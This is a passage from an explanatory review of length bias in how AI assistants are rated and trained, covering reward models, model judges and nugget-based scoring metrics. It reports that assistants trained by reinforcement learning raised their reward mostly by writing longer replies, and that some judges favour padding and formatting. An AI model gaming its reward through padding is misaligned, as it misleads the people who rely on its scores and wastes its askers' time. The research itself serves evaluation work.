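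These figures don't measure length bias, because two responses that differ in length usually differ in content too. The other features are also crude. "Relevance", for example, is a program's estimate of how similar the response is to the prompt, so it can't distinguish a good explanation of inflation from a poor one. If the good explanation is also longer, raters' preference for it will look like a preference for length.

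The responses in PRISM were short by current standards, with a median of 57 words, or about four sentences. A length cap cut off 12.9% of them mid-sentence. PRISM can therefore show that people tended to prefer 80 words to 40, but it can't show whether they would prefer 800 to 400.

### Requests for longer and shorter answers

Chen and colleagues also used automatic rules to search the comments that PRISM's participants wrote on their conversations. They found that 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% asked at least once for a shorter one. These participants had been asked for their opinion, so the imbalance is harder to dismiss than a similar one in a chat log.

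Even so, both figures are rough. A person who read a sample of the comments found that the rules had caught only about one in five requests of either kind. Both shares are therefore probably too low, and the uncertainty is large enough that the true gap could be much smaller. People who have just read only four sentences, the last perhaps unfinished, also have an obvious reason to ask for more.

People who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave length less weight when scoring responses in later ones, and those who had asked for longer responses gave it more. The relative importance they had assigned to factuality, helpfulness and the other qualities didn't predict this weight. Asking users on a settings page how much they value "helpfulness" would therefore reveal little about how long they want answers to be, and asking directly about length would probably work better.

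People also differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23, in units of each person's own spread of scores, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar responses. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to identify who those people were.

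Raters also gave length more weight when the prompt was longer or the topic was controversial, as one would expect if they were judging, at least in part, how much of an answer the request called for.

### How reward models learn from ratings

Reward models can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Long Way to Go*, using three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD has conversations with machine-generated labels. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

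| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average reply before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average reply after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped replies by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. For WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained, which means the assistant had raised its score almost entirely by writing more.

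It may seem odd that a 55.7% preference can produce a correlation of 0.72. Suppose a reward model can learn nothing from the comparisons except that raters choose the longer reply 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, the best it can do is to put every longer reply ahead by

$$\ln\frac{0.557}{0.443} \approx 0.23 \text{ points}.$$

This lead is small, but every longer reply gets it, so the scores follow length very closely and reinforcement learning favours longer replies. The real reward models were not quite this simple, but Singhal and colleagues found that the models made low-confidence predictions on most comparisons and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons for length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

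Singhal and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. For WebGPT, they rewarded the assistant only for writing close to a target of 156 tokens. Its replies beat those of the untrained assistant in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for an assistant trained with the real reward model. Language models made these comparisons in place of human raters, and they may have had a length bias of their own. But that bias can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight replies from the untrained assistant won only 48% of the time, even though those replies were longer than the length-trained assistant's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the untrained assistant's behavior ruled out repetitive filler, so the assistant had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

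Developers have since tried to remove length bias in training, and newer reward models behave differently. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (both averaged under 200 words), and a padded version of the correct one, averaging 477 words. A reward model that judges by correctness should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

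| Reward model | Chose correct solution | Chose it when padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on these problems, but it usually picks the correct solution when that solution is much longer. The four newer models instead penalize padding. Some penalty is reasonable, but theirs sometimes outweighs correctness, most obviously in AllenAI-Llama-8B, which does little better than chance when the correct solution is padded. An assistant trained with such a model might learn to leave out working that a student needs.

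Fein and colleagues also had the reward models score 64 different answers to each of several hundred general prompts. The correlation between reward and length within a prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. The prompts and answers were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the bias toward length seems to have weakened considerably. However, all five models are openly available, and the companies behind the leading assistants don't publish theirs.

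### Length bias in model judges

The evidence on whether model judges favor longer answers looks contradictory. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge chose between pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a standard test set, and the researchers correlated its choices with the difference in length. No correlation exceeded 0.011, which suggests that length bias has almost disappeared.

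Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on pairs of answers written for the purpose. In 50 of the pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. For example, a judge that chose the longer answer 60% of the time and the shorter one 16% would score +0.44. Norman and colleagues had tested all five judges before.

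| Judge | Correlation with length on ordinary pairs (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padding (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Soumik's test is the better guide to length bias as defined here, because it changes the length and keeps the content the same. Ordinary pairs of answers differ in many ways, which can hide a preference for padding. The correlations in the audit are also surprisingly low. Even an ideal judge would presumably favour the longer of two ordinary answers somewhat more often than not, because it is more likely to include what the asker needs. Norman and colleagues themselves limit their conclusion to a single set of grading instructions.

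But 50 pairs is a small sample, so the two negative scores could be chance. All five judges also date from 2025 or earlier. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, gives some support to Soumik's result. Some of those judges strongly favoured a wordier response with the same meaning.

Soumik also included 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other had been cut short. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they were much better at noticing omission than excess, although text that stops abruptly is easy to spot. A judge may well miss an omission when the answer still reads smoothly, as when the replacement bus is left out of the station clerk's reply.

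Formatting had an even larger effect than padding. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. Two people who compared a sample of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A developer who relies on such judges could end up with an assistant that turns a two-sentence answer into a bulleted list.

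### Ratings and outcomes

A high rating means that someone liked an answer, but not necessarily that it helped them. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of help in conversations between students on an undergraduate AI course and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. It covers 1,718 cases, involving 152 students, in which a student was still confused after an explanation, and examines how the student responded to the tutor's next reply.

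Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding and 10% higher odds that the student was confused again. A 20% drop in the odds would lower the average rate of understanding from 11.7% to about 9.6%. Students showed signs of understanding after 16.2% of the shortest quarter of replies, compared with 6.1% of the longest quarter.

Nobody deliberately varied the length of these replies, so length may not have caused the difference. A student with a deep misunderstanding will tend to get a longer explanation and to remain confused afterward. The measure of understanding is also imprecise, because it counts students as having understood if they moved on to another topic without saying they were still confused. Some of them may have given up, like the searchers who click on no results.

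The type of content may matter more than the amount. Replies with an analogy, comparison or example had about twice the odds of being followed by understanding, after allowing for length. But only 90 replies had one, and again, the link may not be causal.

The tutoring study doesn't necessarily conflict with PRISM, because the tutor's replies averaged 442 words, nearly eight times the median in PRISM. An extra 50 words may give readers something they need if the answer was only 50 words long, but another 100 words in a 400-word answer may make what they need harder to find.

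In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions. They showed 179 people the questions and answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each person saw 40 questions, with a mixture of three versions of the answers. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", in about nine words. The other two gave a brief explanation of roughly 24 to 34 words or a long one of 64 to 115.

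People had more confidence in an answer when its explanation was longer, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants had more confidence in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the language models internally assigned to their answers were higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the longer explanations didn't convey.

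This is the strongest evidence here that length itself can mislead readers, but it concerns whether readers believe an answer, rather than whether they prefer it. Most participants were not experts, and they were told not to look up the trivia answers. Someone who can check an explanation, such as a programmer who can run the code, might get more out of a long one.

A very short explanation can also make errors harder to catch. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge 15 pieces of AI reasoning, seven of which had a wrong conclusion. People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium-length ones and 31% in long ones. But there were only seven errors across the three lengths, so the medium-length responses may have contained the easier ones.

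### Wanting detail or trusting length

People give longer answers higher ratings, perhaps because they want the additional detail or because they take length as a sign of knowledge and care.

Several results support the first explanation. PRISM's participants asked for longer answers more often than shorter ones, and those who asked for longer answers also rewarded length more. In Lin and colleagues' encyclopedia experiment, students preferred a paragraph to a bare answer and used the paragraph to check the answer. According to an analysis of model judges cited by Borisov and colleagues, longer responses win mainly because they contain more information.

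The second explanation fits the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which length raised confidence without improving judgment. Participants in PRISM also tended to perceive longer responses as more factual. Those responses may have been more factual, but the participants had no easy way of knowing.

Both explanations could be true at once, and a single weight on length can't separate them. Suppose an answer has $n$ words of needed material and $e$ words of excess, and that its rating is

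$$\text{rating} = c + \beta_n n + \beta_e e.$$

A researcher who knows only the total length, $n + e$, will estimate a mixture of $\beta_n$ and $\beta_e$. If each needed word adds 0.10 points, each excess word subtracts 0.02, and the two word counts vary independently with equal variance, the estimated weight on length is +0.04 per word. Raters would then appear to reward length even though they dislike padding. Statistical corrections for length also fail to separate needed words from excess ones, so they can remove credit for needed detail along with credit for padding.

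To separate the two, researchers would have to vary $n$ and $e$ independently. They could recruit people with a real task, determine in advance which facts each task requires, and randomly give each person one of four answers. These answers might look like the station clerk's replies.

| | No padding | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "At 23:14, but it's a bus tonight, leaving from the front entrance." | The same, plus a remark about the timetable before May |
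| Incomplete | "At 23:14." | "At 23:14, which is later than the last train ran before May." |

If people want useful detail, they should rate the complete answers higher, and padding should not raise the ratings. If they take length as a sign of quality, padding should raise the ratings of both the complete and the incomplete answer. The complete answer without padding and the incomplete one with padding are both twelve words long, so length can't explain any difference between their ratings.

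Each traveller should see only one answer, because anyone who compared all four would learn about the bus from the complete ones. They should rate the answer after reading it and again after trying to catch the train. Travellers who read only "At 23:14" might well give it full marks the first time. The second rating, along with a record of who got home, would show how much the first rating failed to measure.

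Chen and colleagues and Sharmin and colleagues both call for experiments that vary content and length separately. Soumik has already done part of this for model judges with padded and shortened pairs, which people could also rate at little cost. Measuring whether the answers helped would cost more, because participants would need something at stake.

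## Ways to score proportion apart from length

A word count can't measure proportion, because it treats the words an asker needed the same as the words they didn't, and it doesn't show what the reply left out. For example, the station clerk's two twelve-word replies would get the same score.

To score excess and omission, a tester needs an estimate of $N$, the set of things the asker needs. An assessor can write this estimate as a list. Testers without one have used readers' votes, the answer's own text or a judge's impression, but each of these misses something a list would capture.

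### Nuggets and a length allowance

Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, describes a pilot for TREC in which systems answered 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" An assessor read all the answers to a question, listed the nuggets, and marked as *vital* those that a good definition had to contain. The other nuggets were optional, so a system should neither gain nor lose by including them. The assessor then recorded which nuggets each answer contained, counting repeats once. Omission is easy to score from this record, using *recall*:

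$$R = \frac{\text{vital nuggets in the answer}}{\text{vital nuggets on the list}}.$$

Recall alone would give a perfect score to a system that returned the entire document collection. The usual counterweight is *precision*, which here would be the share of an answer's facts that belong in it. But when assessors tried to count every fact in an answer, they found the task unworkable. Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute. Each answer gets an allowance $a$ of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every nugget it contains, vital or optional. If the answer's length is $\ell$, then

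$$P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell \le a \\[4pt] 1 - \dfrac{\ell - a}{\ell} = \dfrac{a}{\ell} & \text{if } \ell > a \end{cases} \qquad\qquad F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2+1)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

The final score, $F_\beta$, combines recall and precision, with $\beta$ setting how much more recall matters. The pilot used $\beta = 5$. The following year's evaluations used the same method, and Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* gives the formula with $\beta = 3$, as $10PR/(9P+R)$. It also describes recall as all matched nuggets divided by the vital ones. That ratio could exceed 1, so the pilot paper's definition, which counts only vital nuggets, must be the intended one.

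Suppose a question has three vital nuggets, and an answer gives two of them plus one optional nugget in 600 characters. Its recall is 2/3, its allowance is 300 characters, and its precision is 300/600, or 0.5. A second answer gives the same nuggets in 250 characters, which is within the allowance, so its precision is 1. The table adds a third answer, which gives all three vital nuggets and the optional one in 700 characters.

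| Answer | Recall | Precision | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 3 | Score, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vital, one optional, 600 characters | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Two vital, one optional, 250 characters | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Three vital, one optional, 700 characters | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The extra 350 characters in the first answer lower its score by 0.23 points if recall and precision count equally, by 0.04 if the weight is 3, and by 0.02 if it is 5. The weight can also reverse a ranking. The short incomplete answer scores higher than the long complete one with equal weights, but lower once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.2.

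With the weights TREC used, padding of this kind probably lowered scores too little to detect. According to the 2004 overview, two systems' average scores on definition questions had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence in a test with 50 questions. A system that padded every answer to more than twice the necessary length might lose less than 0.05.

Voorhees calls the weight of 5 arbitrary, but it matches the assessors' opinions better than a low weight would. Before listing any nuggets, two assessors had marked each answer out of ten for content and for organisation. Both ranked system F first, although its answers averaged 936 characters. System G's answers averaged 165 characters, and one assessor ranked it sixth out of eight while the other ranked it fourth. F also comes first with a weight of 5, but G moves to the top as the weight falls. The agreement is partly due to the assessors' overall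 marks, which emphasised content much more than organisation.

The method catches missing facts and large amounts of padding. It is less reliable at catching small amounts of padding, because an optional nugget that takes 30 characters to state still adds 100 characters to the length allowance, leaving room for 70 characters of filler. It also ignores order, so the fact an asker needs most can come last without lowering the score.

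The largest assumption is about who is asking. For TREC 2004, the organisers imagined an adult native English speaker, an average reader of American newspapers, who had come across an unfamiliar name in the paper. A fact that is vital to this reader may be useless to a specialist. But the organisers stated their assumption, and they also considered what the asker already knew. Each series of questions ended with a request for other interesting facts about the subject, and systems got no credit there for repeating answers to earlier questions.

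TREC later made the distinction between vital and optional nuggets depend less on one person. *Human Question Answering Performance Using an Interactive Document Retrieval System* (Smucker, Allan and Dachev, 2012) describes the 2007 procedure, in which all eight assessors voted on every nugget. For a question about what Yo-Yo Ma and Itzhak Perlman have in common, the nugget that both went to Juilliard got the top weight of 1, and the nugget that both are musicians got 0.625. An answer's recall was the total weight of its nuggets divided by the total weight of all nuggets on the list.

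Smucker and colleagues also replaced the length penalty with time, plotting recall against the minutes a user spends, assuming a reading speed of 225 words a minute. At about five characters a word, the 600-character answer in the worked example takes about 19 seconds longer to read than the 250-character one. Seconds are easier to weigh against a missing fact than a precision score is, though people who skim don't read at a constant speed.

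### Discounting what comes late

The evaluators of 1CLICK, a task at the Japanese evaluation series NTCIR, wanted systems to give phone users the most important information first. Sakai and Kato, in *One Click One Revisited*, explain the *S-measure* they used for this. Each useful item $n$ has a weight $w(n)$, based on assessors' votes, and a *vital string* $v(n)$, the text probably needed to convey it. For a cartoonist's date of birth, the vital string is "1928.11.03". The score is

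$$S = \frac{\sum_{m \in M} w(m)\,\max\big(0,\; L - \text{offset}(m)\big)}{\sum_{n \in N} w(n)\,\max\big(0,\; L - \text{offset}^*(v(n))\big)}.$$

$N$ is the assessors' list, $M$ is the set of items found in the answer, and $\text{offset}(m)$ is the position of item $m$, in characters. The denominator is the value of an ideal text made only of vital strings, ordered from most to least important, with shorter strings first among those of equal weight. $L$ represents the reader's patience. The evaluators set it at 500 characters, which takes about a minute to read in Japanese. An item at position 300 therefore keeps 40% of its value, and one after position 500 counts for nothing.

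A text with fewer useful facts can score higher if they come sooner, especially when the score assumes an impatient reader. For a query naming a resort, one system's text had four useful items and another's had three, but the second put its items nearer the start. With a minute's patience, the second text scored 0.332 and the first 0.200. With half a minute's, the second scored 0.528 and the first 0.120.

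$S$ depends only on where the useful items are, so padding after the last of them doesn't change the score. That suits a reader who can tell where to stop, but not a caller who has to listen to the whole message, so Sakai and Kato added a terseness measure, $T$, which is the total length of the matched vital strings divided by the length of the text. Because $T$ uses the length of each vital string instead of TREC's flat 100 characters, a date gets only as much space as it needs.

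Their example is a question about the three duties of a Japanese citizen. Two systems gave all three duties near the start and scored 0.977 and 0.988 on $S$. They scored 0.014 and 0.400 on $T$, because the first surrounded its answer with a lot of other text. Sakai and Kato combine $S$ and $T$ using the $F_\beta$ formula and suggest weighting $S$ heavily. Even with $\beta = 10$, the combined scores would be about 0.58 and 0.97, so a penalty with a small weight can still substantially lower the score of an extremely padded answer.

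### Nuggets made by language models

Listing and matching nuggets by hand is slow, and language models now do much of it. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes *AutoNuggetizer*, a widely used system in which a model reads the question and a set of documents, writes the nuggets, and labels each one "vital" or "okay". It then reads an answer and decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

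Later evaluations have often dropped the length penalty. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), which covers systems that answer from retrieved documents, scores responses by *strict vital recall*, the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supports. If the judging model matches nuggets correctly, adding text can raise this score but never lower it, so a developer who wants a high score has reason to use nearly all the space available.

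Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, entered seven systems in the next year's track, which allowed reports of up to 1,024 words. Five of the seven averaged more than 750 words. People compared reports from two of the systems, and their preferences didn't simply follow coverage. In the first batch of topics, judging each report as a whole, they favoured a system based on the open model GLM-5, which averaged 754 words and had the lower automated coverage of the two. In the second batch, judging with the help of nuggets, they favoured one based on GPT-5.6-Sol, which averaged 937 words. The topics also differed between batches, so the change in instructions may not explain the switch. But people given a checklist of nuggets may well value coverage more than people judging without one.

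Other tracks and researchers have put back some measure of precision. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) averages nugget coverage with *sentence support*, which is whether an answer's citations back up its sentences. This catches invented facts, but it still rewards a true, properly cited sentence about something the asker doesn't need. The track's assessors checked 24,399 sentences and found a listed nugget in 9,485 of them. The other 61% aren't necessarily all excess, since some may have usefully introduced or connected facts.

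*Insider Knowledge* (2026) includes a measure that responds to length, *nugget density*, the number of nuggets covered divided by the number of sentences. A one-sentence answer with one nugget has a density of 1, while a six-sentence answer with all five nuggets on the list has a density of 0.83. Density is therefore useful only alongside recall. A writer can also raise it by joining short sentences into long ones.

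### Length-controlled win rates and style control

Public leaderboards mostly rank assistants by how often judges prefer their replies. They have no list of what each asker needed, so they try to remove the advantage of length statistically. Borisov and colleagues attribute the *length-controlled win rate* to Dubois and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 for comparisons by a model judge. In simplified form, the chance that model $m$'s reply beats a baseline $b$'s reply to request $x$ is

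$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\, g(\ell_m - \ell_b) + \delta_x\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The $\theta$ terms represent each model's general quality, and $\delta_x$ allows for requests that suit one model better than the other. The lengths of the replies are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $g$ limits the effect of very large differences in length, and $\phi$ is the weight on length. After fitting the equation to the judge's choices, the analyst sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted chance of winning over all requests. The result estimates how often the model would win if its replies were the same length as the baseline's.

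*Style control* on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous replies, works in much the same way:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k d_k\Big).$$

Each $d_k$ is a difference in style between the replies, such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, and $\gamma_k$ is its estimated weight. The adjusted ranking uses only the $\theta$ terms.

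These corrections make it harder to climb a leaderboard just by making an assistant wordier. According to Borisov and colleagues, the length-controlled version's rankings are also closer to Chatbot Arena's. But the correction adjusts for the average effect of length, whether or not a particular question needed the extra words.

Suppose many travellers ask about the last train, and three assistants answer them. One replies only "At 23:14", another adds the replacement bus, and the third adds the remark about May. Voters prefer the reply about the bus to the short one 90% of the time, and the remark about May 60% of the time. If votes across the whole leaderboard put the value of ten extra words at 0.4 on the scale inside $\sigma$, the adjusted win rates are

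$$\sigma\Big(\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.1} - 0.4\Big) \approx 86\%, \qquad \sigma\Big(\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.4} - 0.4\Big) \approx 50\%.$$

The assistant that mentioned the bus loses credit for words that travellers needed. The one that mentioned May scores the same as the short reply, so its excess is neither rewarded nor penalized. If voters on a leaderboard came to dislike long replies, the weight on length would turn negative, and removing it would raise the scores of wordy assistants. Length control helps estimate which assistant would win at equal length, but a test of proportion has to measure whether each assistant chose the right length.

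### Compressing the answer

Another approach is to see how much shorter an answer could be. For *ConCISE*, Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, have a language model shorten an answer in three ways. It writes a summary in new words, picks out the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word it considers unnecessary. Another prompt then checks that each version keeps the original meaning and all names, dates and places. If the answer has $|A|$ words and the shortened versions have $|AS|$, $|ES|$ and $|RW|$, the score is

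$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{|AS|}{|A|} + \frac{|ES|}{|A|} + \frac{|RW|}{|A|}\right].$$

This is a simplified form of the published formula. The three quantities must be the lengths of the shortened versions. The accompanying text defines them as differences in length, but the score would then rise as an answer got wordier. A 100-word answer that can be shortened to 40, 55 and 60 words scores about 0.52, and one that can't be shortened scores 1.

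Ghafari and colleagues tested the score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o made padded versions of the answers by adding repetition and filler but no new facts, and three people rated how concise the answers were. The rank correlation between the scores and these ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, depending on which model shortened the answers. In pairs of answers, the one people found more concise had the better score 90% to 94% of the time. A model that was simply asked to choose the more concise answer agreed with people only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing and may be due to the prompt as much as the model.

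The test included only repetition and filler, so the good results apply only to those kinds of excess. A true but unnecessary fact is harder to detect. In "At 23:14, which is later than the last train ran before May", the check on names and dates would protect "May", which the traveller doesn't need. The score also can't detect omissions, because it measures the answer only against itself. "At 23:14" is almost impossible to shorten, so it would score close to 1 even on the night of the replacement bus, which it doesn't mention.

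Ghafari and colleagues accept that what counts as non-essential depends on the setting, and give the example of disclosures that financial rules require. Borisov and colleagues count how many more characters an answer has than a minimal sufficient answer written in advance, so the standard doesn't come from the answer being scored. Their method still gives a perfect score to a reply that is too short.

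### Asking a judge whether the amount fits

A model judge can consider both the question and the answer, so its rubric (a set of grading instructions) can include whether the answer has the right amount of detail. Some rubrics are designed only to stop the judge from rewarding length. Under the instructions in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), extra content improves a score only if it is correct, relevant, not repetitive and suitably scoped, and a short response that meets a criterion well isn't marked down for being short. These rules give no credit for padding but don't penalize it, so a padded answer could tie with one that has no padding.

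A rubric that covers both directions needs a scale, and judges can misread it. One experiment in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* compared judges' ratings of the "verbosity" of assistant replies, from 0 to 4, with human ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset. The starting rubric was deliberately unsuitable. It was headed "verbosity", but its criteria described a helpful response and asked for both brevity and thoroughness. After every ten ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 revised the rubric using either the judge's results or the judge's own account of how it had decided.

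The transcripts contain several incompatible readings of the same five marks. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, treated 4 as the best mark. It gave a 4 to a very short answer on the grounds that brevity was best, but also wrote that longer answers tended to get higher marks. A further-trained version of the model used 4 to mean "very concise". Claude's revisions also differed between runs. In one, 2 meant the right amount, 0 far too brief and 4 far too long. In another, the scale ran from bare minimum to extremely wordy, and in a third, 4 meant a perfect fit.

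Clearer definitions didn't remove all the errors. Judges still marked long answers as too wordy even when each part added something, and one judge described a shortcut of giving 3 or 4 to anything over three sentences. When an answer about silicon's chemical symbol added other facts about silicon, a judge gave it a 3 for excess, but the human rating was 2. The judge may have been right if the standard is a minimal sufficient answer, but the human raters evidently tolerated a few related facts, so a rubric has to specify which standard applies.

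The choice of revisions made a large difference on 75 new examples. The further-trained judge had a mean squared error of 0.61 with one set of revisions, a typical miss of about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and 2.80 with another, a typical miss of about 1.7 points. These figures come from one random seed and a small judge that started with a misleading rubric. They show how badly a vague rubric can go wrong, but not how often a good judge would misread a careful one.

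Stronger judges with ordinary rubrics also have trouble with HelpSteer2. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rate its replies. Across all the qualities rated, the judges gave the same rating as the humans 39%, 55% and 47% of the time, respectively. A program that ignored the replies and gave a fixed rating would have matched 60% of the time, because human ratings often cluster on one value. A rubric that tells a judge to start from the usual rating can therefore reduce errors without improving its judgment.

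Adding more automated judges may not help much. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three language models and a specialised classifier scored 0.66 for agreement with one another but only 0.31 for agreement with the human ratings. Different instructions may explain some of the gap, since the human raters used the dataset's own guidelines. Still, agreement among several automated judges that an answer is too long is weak evidence that the asker would think so.

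### A specification that could be tested

A judge asked "Is this the right amount of detail?" has to imagine an asker, decide what that person needs, find what is missing or unnecessary, and weigh the faults, all in a single score. A tester could do most of this in advance by writing a specification for each question that states the assumed purpose, the required content, the content allowed without penalty, and the penalties for omission and excess. The specification would cover several askers who use the same words, since a test with only one asker can't show whether an assistant adjusts to different askers.

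Suppose three people ask, "When is the last train to Leeds?" on the night of the replacement bus, and each mentions why.

| Purpose assumed | Content required, with penalty if missing | Content allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Getting home tonight | Time (10); replacement bus and where it leaves (10) | How long the bus takes |
| Writing an article on the new timetable | Time (10); comparison with the old timetable (4) | Date of the change |
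| Checking a printed poster | Time (10) | None |

For asker $k$, let $R_k$ be the required items and $c_i$ the penalty for leaving out item $i$. Let $x_k(A)$ be the number of words in answer $A$ that convey nothing required or allowed, and $p$ the price of each. The answer's total penalty is then

$$\text{penalty}_k(A) = \sum_{i \in R_k \setminus A} c_i + p\, x_k(A).$$

With a price of 0.1 a word, the replies score as follows, and lower is better.

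| Reply | Traveller | Journalist | Poster checker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Time and bus | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Time and comparison | 11 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Time, bus and comparison | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| The reply that fits each asker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third replies have the same number of words, but their penalties differ for two of the three askers because the bus information is required for the traveller and excess for the journalist. An assistant that always gives the same reply can't average zero, so its average penalty measures how much it fails to adjust. If the askers didn't mention their purposes, no single reply could average zero, and a tester would have to compare assistants with the best fixed reply instead.

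The judge then only has to say whether each required item is present and quote any passage that is neither required nor allowed. Marking passages doesn't require deciding how many facts each one contains, so it should be easier than counting facts, which proved too hard for the TREC assessors. Two people could write each list independently and treat any item they disagree about as allowed. In Voorhees's pilot, different assessors produced almost the same ranking of systems, so some disagreement over individual items need not invalidate a comparison between systems.

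The tester can also check the scorer before using it on any assistant. Deleting a required item from a good answer should raise the total penalty by exactly the amount assigned to that item, and inserting ten irrelevant words should raise it by ten times the per-word penalty. If a judge misses many of these planted faults, its scores for real answers aren't reliable. False statements need a separate penalty, since a wrong departure time is worse than a missing one. For assistants that can take actions, the lists can include actions, with a much higher penalty for an unrequested deletion than for an unrequested sentence.

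The penalties are still a matter of judgment, and they can change which reply scores best. At a penalty of 0.1 per word, the best fixed reply gives all three pieces of information. Above 0.2 per word, a reply with only the time and the bus scores better. A higher penalty per word would suit spoken answers, while written answers could have a lower penalty for words that come after everything required. Testers could base the penalties on what real askers lose through mistakes, such as a missed journey or a minute spent reading, and report results at several per-word penalties to show whether the ranking of assistants depends on them.

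## What tests of current assistants find

Researchers have tested whether recent assistants give too much, leave things out or take actions nobody requested, but they usually test for only one of these at a time. An assistant can therefore do well on one test because of a habit that would make it fail another.

### Simple requests in YapBench

Borisov and colleagues published YapBench in January 2026 to measure how much unneeded text assistants write when a short answer is enough. It has 304 English prompts in three classes. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty messages, such as "help" or a row of smileys, which call for a brief request to clarify or a simple acknowledgement. Another 126 are questions with one short, stable answer, and 118 ask for a single command or line of code. The researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each prompt. If that answer has $B_i$ characters and the model's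 reply has $L_i$, the reply's score is

$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max(0,\; L_i - B_i).$$

The minimal answer to "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. "George Orwell wrote 1984." is 12 characters longer, so it scores 12. A model's result in each class is its median score, and its overall result, the YapIndex, is the average of the three medians. Hidden reasoning doesn't count towards the length.

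The published results cover 76 models as of the end of 2025, some listed both with and without reasoning. Lower scores are better.

| Model | YapIndex | Unclear messages | Simple facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
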